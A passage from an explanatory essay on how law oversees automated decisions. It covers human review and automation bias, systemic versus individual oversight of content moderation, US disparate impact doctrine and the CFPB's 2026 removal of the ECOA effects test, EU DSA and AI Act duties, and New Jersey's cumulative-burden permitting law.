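Few organisations have a legal reason to keep a burden ledger or run a monitor. Most rules about automated decisions require human review or a right to appeal for each decision. Fewer rules hold an organisation responsible for the combined effect of its decisions, and in 2026 the United States government withdrew one of the oldest of these rules, which covered lending.

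### A person behind each decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that software makes alone. Many governments have similar rules. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policy documents that call for human oversight, 20 of which restrict "solely" automated decisions.

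The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how EU institutions use personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concentrates on real-time review, when a person can stop a decision before it takes effect. For instance, a reviewer at a welfare office may be able to make sense of income records that contradict each other.

But reviewers tend to trust the software, a habit known as automation bias. In one experiment that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. Reviewers may also lack the authority to overrule the software, or fear the consequences of overruling it if it turns out to be right.

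Green concludes that the vast majority of research finds people unable to provide the oversight that human oversight policies expect of them. He thinks these policies also do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to junior staff. He would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. This would put the whole system under review at the start, but someone would still have to count the burdens afterwards.

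Even perfect reviewers would leave most of a gap between groups. Suppose staff at the payments company checked every hold immediately and released the mistaken ones, which made up a fifth of the holds in each group. The yearly average would fall from 1 hold to 0.8 in group A and from 1.4 to 1.12 in group B, so group B would still have 1.4 times as many holds as group A.

The EDPS describes how the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students lost most. The EDPS saw the problem as the outside advisers' lack of power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Reviewing grades one at a time would also have been a poor way to find the pattern, because a teacher contesting one student's grade could not see what had happened at other schools.

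### Oversight of the whole system

*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) argues that social media companies make too many decisions, too quickly, for anyone to govern those decisions as courts govern speech. In Douek's view, giving users ever more rights of appeal produces "accountability theatre". She wants lawmakers to regulate the choices that companies make before any individual case arises. Setting the score at which a classifier deletes a comment is one such choice, and it affects millions of comments at once.

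In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Kate Klonick, a law professor whose earlier work Douek criticises, replies that Douek is attacking a view nobody holds. She says scholars have described moderation as a system for two decades. She also argues that individual decisions are part of any such system, so nobody can understand the whole without them. If lawmakers treat systemic and individual review as alternatives, users could lose procedural protections that advocates fought to win. She is also wary of Douek's proposal for a new government agency to oversee the least visible parts of moderation.

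On this point the evidence favours Klonick, because each kind of oversight misses problems that the other can catch. If the payments company discovered its ratio of 1.4 and equalised the hold rates, a customer whose rent payment it had wrongly held would still need someone to release the money. Appeals also provide evidence about the system. If reviewers restore 30 percent of the posts that users appeal in one dialect and 10 percent in another, the classifier may be misreading the first dialect. But a company that relied on appeals alone would learn little about groups that rarely appeal.

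### Naming the practice

American law provides a way to examine decisions in aggregate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, without intending to discriminate. The company had required a high school diploma and certain test scores. These requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers and had not been shown to relate to the jobs.

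To win such a case, the plaintiff must usually identify a particular practice and show that it causes the gap. Courts require more than the gap itself because a gap can have causes outside the employer's control, such as who applies, and because an employer liable for every gap might resort to quotas.

This requirement can hide the total disparity. Suppose hiring software has three steps, and each step passes 80 percent of group A's remaining applicants and 72 percent of group B's. The ratio is 0.9 at every step, which looks mild. After all three steps, 51 percent of group A and 37 percent of group B remain, a ratio of 0.73. A plaintiff could still challenge each step, since courts don't treat the four-fifths threshold as decisive and a ratio of 0.9 can be statistically significant with enough applicants. But the employer could then defend each step separately.

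Congress added an exception in 1991. If a plaintiff shows that the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. A model that combines hundreds of inputs into one score seems a good candidate, but the employer might answer that the elements are separable because its engineers can rerun the model without any given input. The exception also covers only one employer's process, so it doesn't help someone refused by a lender, a landlord and an insurer.

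Courts sometimes find a step in a selection process unlawful even when the overall result favors the group that the step disadvantaged. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 percent of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80 percent of white candidates. The state then promoted 23 percent of the Black candidates and 14 percent of the white ones, and argued that its final result was fair. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, and the Black candidates who failed the test had lost theirs.

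The 1978 federal hiring guidelines, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind, come closer to requiring employers to look at the total. They advise most larger employers to check at least once a year whether the total selection process for each job has an adverse impact on any sizeable group. But the rates are calculated per job and per year, so an applicant's refusal counts the same whether it is her first or her tenth.

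### The end of the effects test in lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of characteristics such as race, sex and age. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, recognised an "effects test", the lending version of disparate impact. Under this test, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

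The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, removed the test, effective 21 July 2026. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a neutral criterion breaks the rules only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or harm a group.

For example, a lender might refuse applicants with thin credit files, who are more likely to belong to minorities. Under the old rule, a refused applicant could argue that the lender should also have considered her record of paying rent, if that predicted repayment equally well. Under the new rule, she has to show that the lender chose its policy to exclude people like her. If software made the decision, her case would depend on what the people who built, bought or kept the software intended, because software has no motives.

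The Bureau argues mainly that ECOA's wording does not support disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under laws that mention the results of an action. The employment laws forbid practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA has no such phrase, and the Bureau says that earlier regulators relied only on what congressional committees wrote about the law.

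Critics reply that the Supreme Court described disparate impact in *Griggs* using the phrase "on the basis of", which also appears in ECOA. They also point to section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. Its main prohibition, like ECOA's, doesn't mention effects, yet the Court held in 2015 that the section allows disparate impact claims. The Bureau answers that section 805 contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless unless such claims existed, and that ECOA has no similar provision.

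The committee reports support the critics. A 1976 Senate report told courts and agencies that they were free to examine the effects of a lender's practices as well as its "motives or conduct in individual transactions", which meant they could look at the total as well as at single decisions. The Bureau accepts that the reports point this way but gives the statute's text priority. Courts have not settled the matter. Two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows claims based on effects, although the Supreme Court vacated one of those judgments on other grounds. Two more have assumed that it does without deciding.

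The two sides also disagree about whether lenders should look at totals at all. The Bureau worries that a lender who fears liability will study its results by race and then adjust its policies to balance them, which could itself be discrimination. Critics said the Bureau had given no examples of this, and that lenders, unlike universities, don't have to turn one applicant away to accept another. Some supporters of the change asked the Bureau to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to test their own decisions. The Bureau declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation, so lenders may keep testing but without that assurance.

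Many commenters argued that the effects test matters most for automated credit models, because intent is hard to prove there. The Bureau replied that intentional proxies remain illegal and that the test might discourage developers from using AI to extend credit to more people. It said that, in any case, Congress had chosen this result. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change, and the Bureau adopted it as proposed.

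The rule followed an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to stop using disparate impact wherever they could. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the Bureau told Congress in spring 2026 that it had already stopped using the theory in supervision and enforcement. The Transportation Department announced in June that it would rescind part of its rules, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department followed in July.

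### The lawsuits and the law that remains

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, sued the Bureau in Washington in May 2026. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* sets out the claims. The alliance argues that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the Bureau's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, and that the 32-day comment period was too short. It also disputes the acting director's authority to issue the rule. The alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, so the rule took effect in July.

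On 29 October, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the suit as the second against the rule. Rouzer's (2026) *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* explains that the suit also challenges two other changes, one narrowing the ban on discouraging people from applying and the other restricting special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center represents the plaintiffs, so its account of the rule comes from an advocate.

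A borrower can still bring a disparate impact claim about a mortgage, a home equity loan or a home improvement loan, because the Fair Housing Act covers them. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but repeal would not undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing such claims. Mortgage lenders must report most applications to the government each year, with the applicant's race and the outcome. The public data omit names, so they show each lender's refusal rates but not how often one person was refused.

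Borrowers have lost more protection on credit cards, car loans and most student loans. A borrower can ask a court to reject the Bureau's reading of ECOA, since courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a law. Otherwise she depends on her state. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and Massachusetts used its powers against the student lender Earnest in 2025. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that practices with unequal effects may break state law. Advisers to several banks might reasonably tell them to keep their testing programmes, and one commenter on the rule predicted that most banks would hardly change theirs.

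### Duties in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act takes an approach closer to Douek's. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. Under Article 34, these include risks to free expression and non-discrimination, and platforms must consider how their moderation systems contribute to them. They must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. But the act sets no measure of unequal treatment, so a platform could describe the risk of bias without counting removals per user in any group.

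Platforms must give users a reason for each removal or restriction and send a copy to a public database run by the European Commission. Each entry records the type of restriction, the grounds for it, and whether software detected the content or made the decision. Entries must not contain personal data, so a researcher can count a platform's removals but can't tell whether seven removals affected seven people or one.

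The largest platforms have to report the accuracy of their automated moderation separately for each official language of the EU. This resembles the breakdown that Meta's Oversight Board requested in its decision on a permanent ban. But Arabic and Hebrew are not official EU languages, so the requirement would not have revealed the errors of May 2021. Accuracy figures also don't account for how much each person posts.

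Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content, and to consider both the number of such posts and their share of everything the user posted. An activist with seven violations in 3,650 comments would therefore look very different from someone with seven in 20, although a plain strike count would be the same for both. The article doesn't cover posts that break only a platform's own rules, which lead to many of the strikes on Meta's services.

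The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring and recruitment as high-risk uses, but not content moderation. Under Article 72, a company that provides a high-risk system must collect data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use and check that it still meets the act's requirements. If the system keeps learning after its release, Article 15 requires its developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort later inputs.

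These duties could lead a provider to discover distributional drift, but they don't require it to measure gaps between groups. The bank or employer using the system must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but six months of logs can't show a burden that builds up over five years. The provider may also never see what happened to the people affected, because the bank or employer holds those records.

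These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. According to National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Neither EU law obliges anyone to add up each person's burdens and compare the totals by group. The Digital Services Act does let approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. A researcher could ask for removals per account over several years, with the language of each post, and calculate the gap. She would still need a lawful way to learn which group each user belongs to.

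### New Jersey's permits

New Jersey's Environmental Justice Law requires officials to consider the burdens a neighbourhood already bears when they decide on a new incinerator or power plant. Environmental agencies usually ask whether a new plant would meet its own pollution limits, a test that several plants can each pass even if they are all in one neighbourhood. The governor signed the law in September 2020, and detailed rules took effect in April 2023.

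The law protects "overburdened communities", which are small census areas where at least 35 percent of households have low incomes, at least 40 percent of residents belong to a minority or a state-recognised tribe, or at least 40 percent of households have limited English. It covers certain types of facility, including large sources of air pollution, incinerators, landfills and big sewage plants. A company that wants a permit has to analyse the local burdens and hold a public hearing.

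Officials count how many of 26 "stressors", such as air pollution, contaminated sites and unemployment, are worse in the community than in a typical area that is not overburdened. They then compare that count with the typical count elsewhere in the county or state. If the typical count is 13, a community with 17 already carries a disproportionate burden. The state must then refuse a new incinerator that would add to that burden, even if the incinerator meets every pollution limit. The same incinerator might get a permit in a community with a count of nine.

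Like California's percentiles, a count of stressors does not show how large the differences are. But it gives officials a fixed comparison to apply before the burden grows, and no American or European rule on automated decisions provides one.

There is an exception for new facilities that serve a compelling public interest in the community itself, and a similar need was central to an early dispute. The Passaic Valley Sewerage Commission wanted a gas-fired backup power plant in Newark's Ironbound district after its sewage works lost power during Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and released raw sewage. The district already had several power plants and a large waste incinerator, and residents objected to another source of pollution. The state approved the plant in 2024, with conditions.

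The law may stop a neighbourhood with 17 stressors from getting another, but it can't do much about burdens that already exist. When a facility applies to expand or to renew a major air pollution permit, officials can impose conditions but can't use the law to refuse the application.
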